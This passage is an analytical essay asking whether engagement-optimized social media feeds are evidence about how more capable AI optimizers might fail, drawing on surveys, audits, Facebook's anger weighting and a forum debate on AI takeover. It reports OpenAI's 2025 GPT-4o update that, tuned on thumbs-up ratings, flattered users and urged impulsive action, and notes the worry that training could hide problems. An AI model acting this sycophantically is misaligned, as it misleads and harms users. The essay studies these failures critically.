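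Finally, feeds can lose their users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that turned off personalization for some users of a platform it calls TipTop. Over a month, those users spent 35 percent less time there, a drop of about 2.5 hours, and were more likely to leave altogether. The paper concludes that users value personalization. They may, but people would also leave sooner if the posts that had kept them hooked disappeared. The result shows that users leave a dull feed, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave a harmful one.

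Survey evidence suggests that bad experiences are only weakly linked to leaving a platform. *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* (Motyl, 2025) analyzes a panel of American adults surveyed from March 2023 to January 2025. X had the highest rate of bad experiences and lost more than a quarter of its monthly users, but LinkedIn lost 24 percent even though few of its users reported seeing content that was bad for the world. A third of the people still using X reported such content, at least as large a share as before, so losing users had not led X to fix the problem.

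A company selling AI agents would also face the threat of losing customers, but that threat protects only the customers. If an agent negotiates against someone, or publishes something false about them, that person can't cancel because they never signed up for it.

### Do unhappy users make a company change its metric?

Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if AI develops gradually, many alignment problems will show up first in weaker systems, and industry will work on them for its own reasons. In the forum discussion that followed, readers disagreed about whether Facebook's feed supported this argument.

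One commenter objected that companies would train their systems in ways that hid the problems, so the risk would never look more obvious than it already did. Another expected people to notice, since most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's feed optimized for clicks and that this made people somewhat unhappy. The reply was that this kind of unhappiness doesn't last in a market, because customers dislike the feed and the company switches to a metric that relies less on clicks. The commenter who replied recalled Facebook doing this.

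The same commenter argued that an echo chamber should last longer because it looks fine to the person inside it, though other people can see the harm and put pressure on the company. The commenter was most worried about problems that nobody notices or that nobody connects with the feed. Companies have an incentive to keep making changes until the problems stop being visible, but no incentive to fix those that people don't see. Fixing the visible problems may also create subtler ones.

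Much of this fits what happened. Clickbait annoyed users and companies demoted it, but the weight on angry reactions didn't reduce activity and stayed in place for years. The claim that unhappiness can't last is too strong, though, because people in a collective trap stay on an app they would rather nobody had. The evidence also makes companies look better at correcting themselves than they are, because it includes only faults that someone noticed.

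Two other replies addressed how far the lessons carry over. One participant thought that preventing an AI takeover might be easier to specify than running a good social network, because an outcome nearly everyone would hate is easier to define than a healthy public square. Another imagined a developer who gets a self-driving car to behave by adding 1,001 patches to its objective, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. Few of these patches would help with any other system. Likewise, Facebook's discovery that an angry reaction should get no weight is of little use to someone training an AI agent to do accounts.

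### A chatbot tuned on approval

OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025 with a system that writes its own text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

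OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. That was much faster than Facebook corrected the weight on anger, even though the ordinary tests had missed the fault. But flattery this heavy was easy to spot. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, so a model that flattered people only a little more than before might have stayed in use.

### What may have made the harm worse

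Secrecy probably made it harder to notice what feeds were doing. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write that companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so outside auditors can usually only supply inputs and record outputs. To study X this way, they ran 1,120 accounts controlled by AI agents for 24 days after the November 2024 US election. X has since published its weights, but the public learned how heavily Facebook weighted angry reactions only after an employee leaked documents.

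Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to keep a profitable formula after they learn of its faults. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, Meta showed 10 percent more ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, to only 3 percent more daily users. That is about 7 percent more ads per user. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled. Its free cash flow was −$2.1 billion. A company under this pressure will find it harder to give up some of the time people spend on its apps. Even Altman went on to plan a feed. In a post about OpenAI's principles for the app, he wrote that it should help users achieve their long-term goals, but that anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry" could do that too.

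Recommenders are also under constant attack, as Vendrov and Nixon point out, from intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to raise their own rankings. Some of what looks like an optimizer finding the flaws in its objective is therefore people finding those flaws and posting content that exploits them.

Secrecy and commercial pressure come from the companies, so both would probably also be present at a company building a much more capable system. Most of the features that limited the harm come from the ranker's simplicity, and a more capable system would lose them. This supports the pessimists. But if secrecy and the need for ad revenue caused much of the harm, strong optimization caused less of it, and the case is weaker evidence for the general argument about optimizers.

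### A dose-response test

Researchers could test whether strong optimization causes the failure in feeds by checking whether the gap between engagement and value widens as rankers improve. Similarly, if a drug causes a side effect, a higher dose should usually cause more of it.

The result depends on how one measures the gap. A stronger ranker can fall further short of the best available post and still leave the user better off, as in the favorable case of the value-and-temptation model. Evidence against strong rankers would have to show that the user gets less value as engagement rises.

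We can't predict the direction of the result from theory. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that there is a structural mismatch between what feeds optimize and what people want, need or value. It claims that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, so systems that learn from behavior end up favoring posts that provoke anger, fear or envy. If that explains the mismatch, the effect of a better ranker depends on what it gets better at predicting.

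Suppose value and temptation are unrelated and have equal variance, and a ranker's predictions capture 60 percent of the variance in temptation but only 20 percent of the variance in value. The table shows how the post it picks from 1,000 changes as the ranker improves.

| Variance captured in temptation | Variance captured in value | Value of the pick, compared with a random post |
|---|---|---|
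| 60% | 20% | +0.72 |
| 90% | 20% | +0.62 |
| 60% | 60% | +1.77 |

Meta says it is working toward something like the last row. It told investors that new AI models would let it go beyond "statistical patterns of what types of people engage with what content" and understand what each person cares about (Meta, 2026). That could narrow the gap if Meta used this understanding to serve people's goals. But Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system that can reduce anger can also increase it.

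Even when a recommender gets better at finding what suits people, the extra engagement may not be wholly good for them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a weak recommender as often suggesting a popular default, and a better one as more often suggesting the title that suits the viewer best. In the model, recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal when the viewer decides what to do. Suppose doing something else is worth 0, the best title −0.2 and the default −1, and the bonus is 0.5. If the service recommends the default, its appeal is −0.5 and the viewer does something else. If it recommends the best title, the appeal is 0.3 and the viewer watches it, even though it is worth less than doing something else before the bonus is added.

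In this model, all the extra viewing comes from people like this one, since anyone whose best title was worth more than doing something else would have watched anyway. These extra viewers gain if the bonus stands for time saved on searching, but if it is only a nudge, they have watched something slightly worse than the alternative. People who would have watched anyway can still gain from a better match, though total viewing doesn't measure that gain.

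A good test would run rankers from several years at the same time, on random groups of users and the same pool of posts, and ask every group the same questions about what they saw. Facebook's six-month test of its 2018 formula was similar, but Facebook had changed the ranker's objective, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of optimizing harder.

### Signs from 2025 and 2026

Without such a test, the best available evidence is whether users' experiences got worse while rankers improved. The rankers do seem to have improved, given the 7 percent rise in views on Facebook in late 2025 and Meta's report that the time Americans spent on video there was growing by double-digit percentages a year. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mark Zuckerberg still called the company's recommenders "primitive" compared with what was coming. By the second quarter, according to Meta (2026),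 he was "very optimistic" about building large language models into them.

Total social media use in the United States, however, fell. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), adults reported an average of 2.4 hours a day in the third quarter of 2025, down from 2.7 hours in 2023. People estimate their own time badly, and use of Meta's videos could have risen while other use fell. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that better rankers are steadily gaining influence over adults.

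Reported harm did not clearly rise either. In the panel that Motyl analyzed, the share of users who had seen content they considered bad for the world did not change significantly on any platform. The share who had negative experiences that affected them personally changed significantly only on Nextdoor, where it fell. More users of Reddit and Pinterest reported learning something useful, and more Instagram users reported feeling a meaningful connection with someone.

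These figures cover only current users, which may make the platforms look better than they are. Suppose 40 of a site's 100 users see harmful content, and 25 people leave, including 15 of those 40. The rate falls from 40 percent to 33 percent (25 of the remaining 75), even though the feed hasn't changed. This could have affected the figures for X, which lost so many users.

Teenagers give more cause for concern. In surveys cited in *New data*, 36 percent of American teenagers said in 2022 that they spent too much time on social media. The share fell to 27 percent in 2023 and rose to 45 percent in the next survey. A steady effect of better ranking wouldn't explain the drop. The rise could reflect heavier use, or teenagers hearing more often that their use was a problem.

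Comparing audits from different years would be another way to measure the trend. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry and hostile tweets in early 2023, and Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranked feed amplified toxic and polarizing posts in late 2024. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because the earlier audit used real people's accounts and the later one used AI agents. Audits can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated tests from earlier studies, which had found that watching more than 75 percent of a video made little further difference to what TikTok recommended. In the new tests, watching had a strong effect only if the account finished the video.

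On this evidence, the gap has not widened dramatically for adults. But a flat trend is hard to interpret when staff are correcting the system at the same time, because stronger optimization could be pushing feeds toward harm while corrections push back about equally hard. Similarly, a working thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature however cold it gets outside, and someone who looked only at the indoor temperature might conclude that the weather had no effect. Motyl can't separate the causes, but suggests that pressure from advertisers, lawsuits and regulators explains some of the improvements, and that companies may also have realized that better experiences are good for business.

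### How far should the case move anyone?

Bayes' rule shows how much the case should change someone's mind. A person might start with even odds between two hypotheses about stronger optimizers, one that serious failure is likely and the other that failures will be mild. To update, they multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the probability of the evidence under the first, then divide by its probability under the second. The probabilities below are illustrative.

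| Description of the evidence | Probability if serious failure is likely | Probability if failures are mild | New odds of serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A mixed, partly corrected record" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 |
| "Some failure occurred" | 0.95 | 0.8 | About 1.2 to 1 |

The chance of serious failure falls from 50 to 33 percent with the first description and rises to 54 percent with the second. Both descriptions are true of the same feeds, so two people who agree on every fact could draw opposite conclusions.

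The usual rule is to use the most detailed description one has. Someone who knows that the record is mixed and partly corrected also knows that some failure occurred, and the shorter description leaves out the corrections. Using the fuller description favors the hopeful lesson, but it also requires estimating how likely a mixed record would be if stronger systems were going to fail seriously. If simple rankers with short horizons would have done only modest harm in any case, a mixed record is nearly as likely under this pessimistic hypothesis as under the hopeful one. Raising its probability under the pessimistic hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1.2, or a 45 percent chance of serious failure, which is close to the even odds we started with.

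Feeds became a standard example because many people thought they had gone wrong. If someone looks over ten widely used optimizers and picks the worst to discuss, it will almost certainly show some failure under either hypothesis, so that failure should not change the odds. A fairer test would choose the systems before looking at their results, and include some that seldom come up in these debates, such as spam filters and route planners.
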